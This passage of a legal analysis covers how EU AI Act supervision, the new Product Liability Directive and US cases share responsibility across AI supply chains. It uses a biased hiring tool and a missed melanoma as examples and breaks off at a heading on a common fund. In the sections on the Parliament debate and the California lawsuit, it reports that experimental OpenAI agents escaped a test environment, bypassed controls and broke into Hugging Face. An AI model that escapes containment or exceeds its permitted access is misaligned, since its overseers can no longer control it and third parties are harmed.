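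This arrangement makes sense when one group makes both the model and the tool, because a single authority can then examine them together. But it leaves supervision divided in chains like the applicant's, where knowledge is already divided between companies. The national authority can examine the vendor's hiring records and the AI Office can examine the foundation model, but both examinations are needed to find out how the two penalties combined.

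### When the fault may lie in the model

A national authority investigating the vendor's tool can obtain the vendor's documentation and the tool's training and test data. Suppose the authority traces 5 points of the penalty to the hiring records and suspects that the other 3 come from the foundation model, but cannot get the information to confirm this. Once it has made "all appropriate efforts" to get that information, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request under Article 75(3). Within 30 days, the AI Office must supply "any information that the AI Office considers to be relevant" to whether the tool complies.

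That wording lets the AI Office choose what to pass on. Article 75(3) also applies the procedure for requests between national authorities set out in the EU's general regulation on market surveillance. Under that procedure, an authority may refuse a request that is poorly substantiated or would "substantially impair" its own work (European Union, 2024, consolidated text). A unit of 36 people might have reason to refuse on the second ground.

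Under Article 88(2), the national authority can also ask the Commission to use its powers over the model if this is necessary and proportionate. However, the AI Office may have no good basis for ordering the model provider to remove the 3-point penalty. Article 93 allows it to request measures that bring a provider into line with its duties, such as documentation, or that reduce a systemic risk. A mild bias against CV gaps is hard to fit under either heading. Article 93 also covers restricting or withdrawing a model, but that would be an extreme response to one fault in one use. The national authority would therefore probably have to make the vendor correct for the model's bias in the finished tool.

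National authorities can also make requests about systems that the AI Office supervises, such as the model provider's own hiring tool. An authority that suspects a breach can refer the matter to the AI Office under Article 75(2a), giving the facts, the provisions at issue and its reasons. The AI Office must "take utmost account of the request" and reply within four months, giving reasons if it decides not to act. This is slow compared with the maximum of 15 working days that a national authority can give a provider to correct a non-compliant system.

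A third arrangement, in Article 75(2), covers general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly for a high-risk purpose, such as a chat system that can rank CVs. If national authorities have sufficient reason to think such a system breaks the rules, they must cooperate with the AI Office to evaluate it. The AI Office usually supervises alone when the same group made both the system and its underlying model, so this arrangement now matters mainly for chat systems that one company has built on another's model.

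Providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office's supervision must report serious incidents to the Office, which must promptly inform the national authority where the provider or its representative is based. Serious incidents include deaths, damage to infrastructure and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so an unfair score could qualify if it amounted to unlawful discrimination. But the provider would first have to notice the pattern, which is difficult if each rejected person sees only their own result.

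The vendor can also complain about its supplier. Article 89(2) gives "downstream providers", the companies that build systems on a model, the right to lodge a reasoned complaint with the AI Office, for example that the model's documentation was inadequate. The article sets no deadline for a reply, and a small vendor may hesitate to complain about a company whose model it cannot easily replace. The employer and the applicant are not downstream providers, so they do not have this right.

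### A national order based on an AI Office finding

The law on composite procedures applies directly when national authorities and the AI Office contribute to one decision, because both are public authorities. The main cases concern other fields, however, so applying them to the AI Act involves some inference.

Suppose the AI Office tells a national authority that the foundation model penalises gaps, and the authority orders the vendor to withdraw its tool. The national authority is probably the decisive one, because the AI Office has only supplied information and the market surveillance regulation leaves the requesting authority responsible for its investigation. National courts would then review the order and could ask the Court of Justice about the AI Office's finding through a preliminary reference, although it is uncertain whether purely technical information is an act whose validity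 the Court can examine.

This answer depends on the national authority's freedom to disagree with the AI Office, as in Borelli and Berlusconi, but an authority without access to the model can hardly check what the Office tells it. A court that reviewed only the authority's reasoning could miss the AI Office finding that decided the case.

#### When the Commission's decision is binding

If member states disagree about a ban, the Commission decides. Suppose the vendor ignores the order, and a Spanish authority provisionally bans the tool. Authorities in other countries have three months to object. If a German authority does, Article 81 requires the Commission to consult the Spanish authority and the vendor, and then decide whether the ban is justified. If it is, every member state must take "appropriate restrictive measures". If it is not, Spain must lift the ban.

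The closest precedent for challenging such a decision is *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2026. The Irish data protection authority had investigated WhatsApp and circulated a draft decision, but its counterparts in other countries objected. The European Data Protection Board, an EU body, settled the dispute with a decision binding on the Irish authority. The Board found breaches and required changes to the proposed fines, and the Irish authority then fined WhatsApp €225 million.

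The General Court refused to hear WhatsApp's action against the Board because it regarded the Board's decision as an intermediate step. In February 2026 the Court of Justice disagreed. It held that WhatsApp could challenge the decision in the EU courts, even though the decision was not addressed to WhatsApp, because the Board had taken a final position that the Irish authority could not change. The Court sent the case back without ruling on whether the Board was right. De Bandt's *WhatsApp Ireland ruling in case C-97/23 P unlocks direct challenges*, a law firm's commentary, notes that WhatsApp had also sued in Ireland and leaves open whether the ruling extends beyond data protection.

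Under the AI Act, the Commission settles disputes rather than the Act's own board. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) cites researchers who describe the board's tasks as limited to advice and coordination. The Commission's decision under Article 81 resembles the one in WhatsApp's case because national authorities cannot reverse it, so the vendor could probably challenge it in the EU courts. The main counterargument is that the phrase "appropriate restrictive measures" leaves member states some choice, whereas the Irish authority had none on the points that the European Data Protection Board had decided. A cautious vendor would both challenge the Commission's decision within the deadline and sue over the national order, because Iccrea lost its chance by choosing the wrong court.

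| Situation | Decisive authority | Courts that can review its decision | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Office orders changes to a system under its sole supervision | AI Office | EU courts | Settled |
| A national authority withdraws a tool after receiving information from the AI Office | National authority | National courts | Inferred from the market surveillance regulation |
| The Commission upholds a disputed national ban | Commission | EU courts | Inferred from WhatsApp's case |
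| Nobody objects to a national ban, and other countries copy it | Authority that issued the first ban | Courts of that country | Inferred from the visa ruling |

The last situation could be the most difficult for the vendor. If no one objects within three months, the Act treats the Spanish ban as justified, and the other national authorities must restrict the tool too. If courts followed the visa ruling, a German court could review how the German authority acted but not whether the Spanish authority was right about the tool.

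#### What the vendor must be told

The procedural rights in Article 18 of the market surveillance regulation apply to national orders under the AI Act and to the AI Office's own measures. An order must state "the exact grounds on which it is based", and the authority must tell the company its remedies and the deadlines for using them. The authority must also give the company at least 10 working days to comment before issuing the order. If the matter is too urgent for that, it must hear the company afterwards.

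The vendor has these rights against the national authority. The "exact grounds" very likely include what the AI Office found, though this is an inference from EU court rulings that required decisions to give another authority's reasons when those reasons settled the outcome. But the national authority must also protect the model provider's trade secrets, so the vendor might learn that the model penalises gaps without seeing the tests that support this finding, which would make it difficult to rebut.

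Article 18 also does not ensure that the right authority hears the right company. The vendor can comment to the national authority but not to the AI Office, which made the finding. The model provider knows most about the model but has no right under Article 18 to comment on the order, because the order is not addressed to it.

When the AI Office supervises a tool itself, Article 75d gives the company access to the file, but not to "correspondence between the AI Office and those authorities", meaning national authorities. A national authority's opinion could therefore influence the result without the company seeing it. The AI Office may disclose whatever it needs to prove a breach, and the same article requires full respect for the rights of the defence. A court would probably not let the AI Office rely on an undisclosed opinion, but the company might struggle to discover that the opinion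 existed.

Article 75a(5) lets national officials investigate on the AI Office's behalf, using their powers under national law. If they broke a purely national rule while collecting evidence, a challenge to the AI Office's final decision could fall into the gap that Brito Bastos describes. When an on-site inspection needs a judge's permission, the Act lets the national judge check that the planned measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but the legality of the AI Office's decision is "subject to review only by the Court of Justice of the European Union".

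### What the applicant can ask for

The applicant does not receive the notice or hearing that Article 18 gives companies. Her main right against the companies' conduct comes from Article 85, which lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to the relevant market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but Article 85 does not require it to investigate her case or give her a reasoned reply. By contrast, a national authority that refers a suspected breach to the AI Office, perhaps after a complaint like hers, gets both a deadline and an explanation.

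Article 85 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the duties most relevant to her, such as the vendor's duty to check its data for bias, start only in December 2027. Until then, a complaint could concern a prohibited practice, for example, but not a breach of those duties.

She may do better with an equality body, a public organisation that deals with discrimination. Under Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation on a high-risk system through the market surveillance authority. If the documentation is not enough to establish whether someone's rights were infringed, they can ask the authority to organise technical tests. One test could score her CV with the gap filled in, which she could not arrange herself.

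#### An explanation from the employer

The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 will probably have no practical effect on hiring until 2 December 2027. Appleton reports that it was postponed to that month, but the start date is less clear. The amending law delays parts of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which has applied since August 2026. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the delayed parts include the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

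Some applicants may have to wait longer, because Article 111's exemption for older systems with an unchanged design covers the companies that use them as well as those that make them. An employer with such a tool could argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 at all. The applicant would then have to rely on data protection law.

Even when Article 86 applies, it offers less than the visa ruling gave R.N.N.S.

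| | Refused visa applicant | Rejected job applicant under Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| How the person gets the information | In the refusal | By asking the employer |
| Who else contributed | The state that objected | No duty to name the vendor or model provider |
| Why | The specific ground and, where appropriate, the essence of the reasons | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |
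| Where to contest that contribution | An authority that can explain the remedies in the objecting state | No equivalent |

The employer could probably satisfy Article 86 by telling the applicant that she was rejected because software scored her CV at 68, below the cut-off of 70. She might argue that a meaningful explanation of "the main elements of the decision" must mention the gap. That reading is reasonable, but the employer does not know about the penalty, and Article 86 does not oblige the vendor to investigate it.

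### US state laws on large developers

Three US states avoid much of this division by regulating only model developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027 on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who will have 72 hours to report incidents. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

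These three laws impose duties on developers based on their size and the kind of model they build, whereas the AI Act also regulates the companies that adapt and use models. The three laws would not normally cover the hiring vendor or the employer. That makes supervision simpler, but the applicant would have to rely on other laws, such as those on discrimination, for any remedy against the companies that scored and rejected her.

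## Who compensates the injured person

The authorities that enforce the AI Act can fine a company or order it to change its tool, but they cannot award compensation to someone the tool has harmed. That person usually has to sue. Since 1985, EU rules on faulty products have made manufacturers pay even if they were not careless. The Product Liability Directive of 2024 replaces those rules for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*. The new rules should help a patient injured by an AI tool, but probably not the rejected job applicant.

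### Software as a product

Under the old rules, it was uncertain whether software counted as a product. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *liability for defective products* (2024), expressly includes it, whether a company installs it on a device or provides it over the internet. Anyone who develops software, including the provider of an AI system, counts as a manufacturer. So does a company that puts its own name on someone else's product. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French news article, points out that this covers businesses that sell AI agents under their own brand.

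Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer does not supply it commercially. If a vendor builds an exempt model into a product it sells, the vendor is liable for the model's defects and the developer is not.

Only individuals can claim, and only for three kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work;
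- loss or corruption of data that the person does not use for work.

Compensation also covers the financial consequences of such damage, for example lost income after an injury.

### A missed melanoma

Suppose a vendor fine-tunes a foundation model on photographs of skin lesions and sells it to hospitals as a tool for deciding which patients need a specialist. Few of the photographs show dark skin. The tool misses 4 in 100 melanomas on light skin and 20 in 100 on dark skin. It classifies one patient's melanoma as harmless, his doctor relies on the result, and the cancer spreads before anyone treats it. His losses come to €300,000.

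| Company | Position under the Directive | A defence it could try |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Manufacturer of the tool, and liable for defective components that it built in | Nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time |
| Model provider | Manufacturer of a component, liable if the model was defective and made the tool defective | The defect comes from the tool's design or the vendor's instructions |
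| Hospital | Not liable just for using the tool, but counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies it | The defect is in a part that the hospital's changes did not affect |

If the vendor or model provider is outside the EU, the patient can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

The patient can sue the vendor without knowing whether the fault came from the foundation model or the photographs, because the vendor is liable either way. He needs to know only if he also wants to sue the model provider. This spares the patient, who is least able to trace the harm, much of the difficulty of doing so.

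#### When a modifier becomes a manufacturer

The hospital could become a manufacturer by retraining the tool on its own photographs if the modification is substantial, the vendor did not control it, and the hospital then puts the modified tool into service. The Directive takes its threshold for a substantial modification from product safety law, which probably includes the AI Act's definition. Where safety law has no threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the hazard, adds a new one or increases the risk.

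A modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect is in a part it did not affect. That may be simple for a car with a new engine and faulty brakes, but a fine-tuned model has no such separate parts. Domingues and colleagues found that narrow training could change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. The modifier, not the patient, has to deal with this difficulty of proof.

Control also matters for the model provider. A manufacturer that authorises or consents to a modification cannot escape liability by showing that the defect arose later. A model provider that sells fine-tuning as a service arguably authorises the modifications its customers make, and might therefore be liable for a defect that came from the vendor's photographs. The provider would reply that the tool's design was to blame, which is a defence for component makers. The text does not settle which argument should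 win.

#### Whether the tool was defective

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public may expect or the law requires. One missed melanoma would not prove a defect, since no test finds every cancer. The difference between 4 and 20 in 100 is much better evidence. The vendor could not fix this by warning in the manual that the tool is less reliable on dark skin, because the introductory text specifies that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. If a product is meant to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm is, the court must also consider its failure to do so.

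The vendor's best argument might be that doctors without the tool miss just as many melanomas on dark skin. That would be relevant to what the public may expect, but a hospital that bought the tool to find more cancers would probably expect better.

Courts must also consider how a product will foreseeably work with other products. This could help the patient in Schnurr's hospital example, where the monitoring system raised the alarm late because another vendor had updated its risk scores. If the monitoring system's vendor should have expected such updates, the system could be defective for not allowing for them.

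#### Getting the evidence

The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The vendor might have to hand over its error rates by skin type. According to the introductory text, courts can also require a company to create new documents that compile or classify what it already holds. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who may attend a hearing.

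This disclosure duty applies to defendants, while national law governs disclosure by third parties. If the patient sues only the vendor, he may not get the model provider's test results, so he has a reason to sue both companies even if he expects the vendor to pay.

Courts must also presume certain facts in the patient's favour, although the defendant can try to disprove them.

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes |
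|---|---|
| The defendant did not disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
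| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption is probably the most important for AI. The Directive's introductory text mentions machine learning as a reason why a case may be too complex to prove in the usual way. A claimant does not have to explain how the system works or how that makes the causal link harder to prove. In the melanoma case, the error rates might show that a defect is "likely", but the Directive does not define that word, and national courts could interpret it differently.

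The second presumption will be weaker until August 2028, when the AI Act's delayed requirements for AI in regulated products start to apply. Until then, the patient would have to show a breach of other safety rules, such as those on medical devices.

#### Who pays first, and who pays in the end

If the vendor and the model provider are both liable, they are jointly and severally liable, so the patient can claim the full €300,000 from either. He has to establish that each company is liable, whereas Kočner did not have to prove which authority was at fault. The vendor cannot reduce the amount by arguing that the doctor should have checked the result, because a manufacturer's liability does not fall when a third party contributed to the harm. It can fall if the patient himself was at fault, for example if he ignored a letter asking him to return.

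A company that has paid can seek recourse from the others. The Directive leaves the division of the cost to national law. If the vendor pays €300,000 and a court holds the model provider responsible for a third, the vendor recovers €100,000.

An exception protects small software makers. A manufacturer that builds their software into its product cannot recover compensation from them if it waived that right by contract. The software maker must be a small enterprise or microenterprise, which under the EU definition means it has fewer than 50 staff and turnover or assets below a set limit. The injured person can still sue the software maker.

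The exception suits a two-person firm that writes a component for a large medical company. In many AI supply chains, however, a large model provider supplies a small vendor, so the exception does not help the vendor. The large provider may try to obtain a similar waiver through its standard terms. The Directive prohibits contract terms that limit liability towards the injured person, but leaves recourse between companies largely to national law. A small vendor could therefore have to pay for a defect in a model it could not inspect.

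### Germany is ready, Austria is not

The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. The German parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding (2026), *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week (press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026)). The German rules will cover apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas (2026), *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

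Austria is late in putting the Directive into national law. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that public consultation on the Austrian draft had ended on 12 November and that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Under general EU law, a directive cannot by itself impose duties on private companies. An Austrian patient might therefore have to sue under the old law or seek compensation from the Austrian state for the delay. Courts must interpret the old law in line with the Directive as far as the old law's wording allows.

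Januschewsky, who develops an app, also argues that the new liability rules matter more to small software businesses than the AI Act does. This is plausible because all of these businesses make software, but few build high-risk systems. However, software such as an invoicing app will seldom injure anyone, so the most likely claims against them concern lost data.

### What the job applicant can claim

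The applicant lost the chance of a job, which is not one of the three kinds of damage. Under the Directive's introductory text, discrimination and purely economic loss do not trigger liability on their own. The same exclusion applies to money lost through an AI agent. ActuIA reports that in October the bank JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details.

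She might have a claim under the Directive if the rejection caused a medically recognised psychological illness, but she would also have to show that a hiring tool that scores people unfairly is unsafe. Such a case would be unusual. The Directive does not rule out other claims, and she has better options under equality and data protection law.

EU equality law prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. Women may be more likely than men to have gaps in their CVs because they more often stop work to care for children. If so, penalising gaps could be indirect sex discrimination. Once the applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. The Court of Justice held in *Meister* (2012) that rejected applicants have no right to see the employer's information about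 whom it hired, but that a court may count a complete refusal to disclose against the employer.

This avoids the need to separate the 3-point penalty from the 5-point one, because the employer has to justify the result as a whole. But she needs evidence about other applicants, which her own rejection doesn't provide. Her claim would also be mainly against the employer, not the companies that made the tool.

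Data protection law can make companies further up the supply chain liable. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, anyone harmed by a breach of the regulation can claim compensation, including for distress. If several companies took part in the same processing and were responsible for the harm, each is liable for the full amount and can recover the others' shares from them. The GDPR already provides the joint liability that the Product Liability Directive does not give the injured person, though she must prove a breach and actual damage.

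In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. The GDPR restricts such decisions. A score of 68 that leads to automatic rejection looks similar, so the vendor might have to answer for it even though the employer chose the cut-off. However, SCHUFA calculated scores for its own business, while a hiring vendor might process CVs only on the employer's instructions, which would leave the employer as the main defendant. The model provider is the hardest to claim compensation from, especially if the vendor runs a downloaded copy of the model and the provider never receives the applicant's data.

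She could also sue the vendor for negligence, but she would need to prove that it was careless, and courts in some countries seldom award damages for purely economic loss in such cases.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022 to make negligence claims over AI easier. Under the proposal, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some circumstances would have presumed that a company's fault caused a system's output. The Commission gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example of where the directive would help.

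The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law and make the economy more competitive (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Under the proposal, the applicant would still have had to prove fault, for instance that the vendor did not check its hiring records for bias. But she would not always have had to prove how that failure lowered her score, which is the part she is least able to investigate.

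The European Parliament returned to the question in October 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. The parties that usually support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, disagreed in a debate on a global framework for AI. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and wanted the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, argued that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that its manufacturer has to pay for the damage. She wanted a liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI.

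Arba Kokalari, the centre-right member who led the Parliament's work on the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, answered that the EU already has a full rulebook in the Act, parts of which are not yet in force. According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has also said repeatedly that the Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. The disagreement does not entirely follow party lines. In the same interview, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, names Axel Voss, also from the centre-right, among the members who see gaps in the law.

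Kokalari has a reasonable point about timing, because legislators cannot know how well rules will work before they apply. But the AI Act is mainly about preventing harm and does not give an injured person a claim for damages, so applying it fully would not fill this gap.

Van Sparrentak's comparison with a phone charger also helps her case less than it seems to, because the new Product Liability Directive will already apply if AI causes a fire or an injury. The stronger argument for further rules is that the directive leaves out some kinds of harm. The break-in at Hugging Face shows two of its limits, because the victim was a company and the models were experimental ones that OpenAI had not placed on the market. The directive also leaves out the applicant's lost chance of a job.

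Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has floated liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Rules limited to such models would cover Hugging Face's situation but would not help the applicant.

### A hiring vendor in court: *Mobley v Workday*

No EU court has yet ruled on a case like the applicant's, but a US federal court in California is hearing one. Derek Mobley sued Workday. More than 11,500 organisations use the company's software, including to screen job applicants. He and the other plaintiffs allege that the software's AI features discriminate by race, sex, age and disability.

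In July 2024 the court allowed a claim to proceed that Workday, the vendor, had acted as the employers' agent (Blycha, Myint and colleagues 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI*). US employment law mainly regulates employers, and Workday was not hiring anyone. If the claim succeeds at trial, a vendor could be directly liable to applicants it has no contract with.

In May 2025 the court provisionally let people aged 40 or over join a collective age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the court again refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday in June 2026. According to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*, the company argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply to it, an argument the judge called "odd". These rulings decided only which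 claims could continue and who could join them, not whether the software discriminated.

Workday is now trying to break up the group. On 10 November 2026 it asked the court to end the collective claim and to reject nationwide classes that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments:

- It is a software vendor and made none of the hiring decisions.
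- Two different companies built the three disputed features, trained them on different data, and left each customer to switch them on and configure them.
- For most of the people who joined, there is no evidence that the features scored or screened them.
- The plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

The first argument relies on the formal power to decide, much like the test in Borelli and Berlusconi. It is weak if recruiters never see the people the software ranks last. The last argument is stronger, because if applicants fared equally badly whether or not the employer had switched on the AI, something else may explain the rejections. But most applicants anywhere are rejected or hear nothing, so comparing those outcomes could miss a real difference in who gets through.

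The third argument shows why records matter. An applicant cannot see whether software scored her, so she needs data from the employers or the vendor to prove that she belongs in the case. A hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027.

### *People of California v OpenAI Foundation*

California has sued the models' developer directly. The state's attorney general filed the case in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous without adequate safeguards, missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment, and misled the public about its precautions. It relies on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

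These are allegations, and the court has not yet ruled on them. Some facts are less disputed. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in August that experimental models had bypassed controls and compromised Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. The number of incidents may be more disputed. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases.

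The lawsuit would do little to compensate anyone. The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the return of money that OpenAI improperly obtained, and penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total at most $400,000. They could be far larger if it counted each misled customer separately. Either way, the penalties would not compensate Hugging Face or its users, who would need to bring their own claims for damages.

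In autumn 2026, several US senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses the models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Liability for users would cover deployers, whom the three state laws on frontier developers mostly leave out. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed by the time it ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

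### When the company at fault cannot pay

Character.AI let people talk to chatbots that played characters. Megan Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, in Florida after her teenage son died by suicide. She also sued Google, which had supplied technology to the company.

In May 2025 a federal court refused to dismiss most of the case. It treated the app as a product, so the rules on defective products could apply. It also allowed claims to proceed that Google had made a component of the product and had aided and abetted the harm. *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026), a Bloomberg Government commentary by the lawyer Lena Kempe, says that Google provided cloud services and specialised chips that were essential to the app. Kempe concludes that the whole AI supply chain could now face lawsuits.

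The court held only that Google could be liable if Garcia proved her factual allegations, which a court assumes are true when deciding a motion to dismiss. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so the case will not show whether the component theory would have succeeded at trial.

Other families also brought claims, and on 12 October 2026 Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes court papers in which the company blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and planned to auction its assets, with an opening bid of $20 million from Disney.

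Suppose a family had a valid claim for $5 million, the auction raised only the opening $20 million, and the debts, including the family's claim, came to $50 million. If all creditors ranked equally, each would receive 40 cents on the dollar, and the family would get $2 million. If other injured people had claims worth a further $50 million, the family would get $1 million. Legal costs and creditors entitled to be paid first would reduce that amount further.

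A claim against Google could make up some or all of the difference, because Google can afford to pay and can normally still be sued when another company is bankrupt. The amount depends on state law. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. If a jury there held Google 20% responsible, the family could collect $1 million from Google and would have to seek the remaining $4 million in the bankruptcy.

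The EU's joint and several liability would protect the melanoma patient better if the vendor went bankrupt, since he could claim all €300,000 from the model provider. But he would first have to establish that the model provider is liable. If the fault came only from the vendor's photographs and the model provider had no control over the fine-tuning, the patient would have to rely on the vendor's insurance, a malpractice claim against the hospital or a public compensation scheme. The Directive allows member states to set up such schemes for victims of insolvent companies, but does not require them to.

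## Dividing responsibility by control, by role or jointly

Case by case, courts are deciding which companies in an AI supply chain have to pay, as in *Mobley v Workday*. Legislators could set a general rule instead. There are six serious candidates, and the choice between them would determine which companies the melanoma patient could claim from.

| Rule | Who pays the patient | Main argument for it |
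|---|---|---|
| Liability follows control | Whoever controlled the layer where the fault arose | That company could have prevented the fault |
| Liability follows a fixed legal role | The holder of the role, for example the vendor as system provider | Everyone knows the answer in advance |
| The deployer answers first | The hospital | The patient knows the hospital, and it chose the tool |
| The model provider answers first | The company that trained the foundation model | It can usually pay, and one correction helps many users |
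| All answer jointly | Any liable company, for the full amount | The patient does not lose out if one company is bankrupt |
| A common fund pays | A fund financed by the industry | The patient does not have to prove who was at fault |

Legislators can combine these rules. EU product liability law uses roles to decide which companies are liable and then makes those companies jointly liable.

### The case for each rule

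The argument for dividing responsibility by control comes from the economics of accidents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Steven Shavell's 1987 analysis to AI, under which the party that can reduce expected harm most cheaply should be liable. If the vendor can fix a fault for €10,000 and the hospital can catch it only by spending €200,000 on second opinions, the vendor should pay. But where several parties can each reduce the harm, any party that escapes liability has too little reason to do its part, which is an argument for sharing liability. The control rule also works best if the company in control understands the risk, which it may not if it sees only its own part of the chain.

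Assigning responsibility by role avoids the need to establish who controlled what. The vendor knows before it sells the tool that it will be liable, so it can buy insurance and set its price accordingly. But the role may fall on a company that cannot correct the fault, such as a recruitment agency that only put its name on someone else's tool.

Those who would hold the deployer responsible first often compare an AI system to an employee. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out this argument. An employer generally pays for harm its employees cause at work, even if it was careful itself. If it could avoid that liability by giving the same task to software, it would have a reason to replace staff. US courts add the employee's share of fault to the employer's. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, the jury assigned 19% to the employee and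 45% to the employer, and the court treated the employer as 64% at fault, which is above the 60% threshold at which Pennsylvania makes one defendant liable for the whole loss.

The comparison is weaker for a small deployer, which can train and supervise an employee but not a foundation model. Blycha and colleagues warn that deployers held liable without fault might stop using AI agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

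The argument for holding the model provider responsible first appears in a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. Justice Traynor of the California Supreme Court reasoned that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost across its customers. Nguyen and colleagues think this reasoning applies to most companies that train or deploy AI. It is especially strong for foundation models, because so many organisations depend on so few providers. But a provider that had to pay for every misuse would pass the cost on to all its customers, including those who use the model carefully.

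#### Joint liability and what jurors do

Nguyen and colleagues favour joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care and together cause an indivisible harm. They cite Nevada and Oregon, which usually limit each negligent defendant's liability to its own share but make exceptions for some pollution cases. In discrimination cases involving certain automated decisions, a law Colorado adopted in 2026 instead apportions responsibility between developers and deployers by relative fault. If courts take this to limit what each company pays, a job applicant would be unable to recover a bankrupt employer's share.

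Part of Nguyen and colleagues' case rests on an experiment with 199 people in the United States, who acted as jurors in two of four invented cases. The participants first divided the fault between the victim, the company that ran the AI system, the person who used it and the system itself. They then learned that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and divided the fault again. (Nguyen and colleagues call the company that ran the system the "deployer", but it is closer to what the AI Act calls a system provider.)

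Thirty-six percent of the participants blamed the AI system in at least one case. One of them first assigned 10% of the responsibility to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the system. In the second round, the same participant divided responsibility among the remaining three, with 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user. The victim's share more than doubled and the company's fell, although the facts were the same.

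Of the 97 answers that had blamed the system, 71 moved some of that blame to the victim or the user. Part of this shift occurred because the remaining shares have to add up to 100%. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift in 26 of 95 answers. Joint liability would protect a victim when the blame moves to a user who cannot pay, but not when it moves to the victim, whose compensation then shrinks.

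The experiment also tested whether jurors who know about joint liability would blame a company just to make it pay. Few changed their answers in that way. But for a version of the rule that applies once a defendant is 51% at fault, the estimated effect was 6.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.3 to 14.9), which is too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect.

#### A common fund

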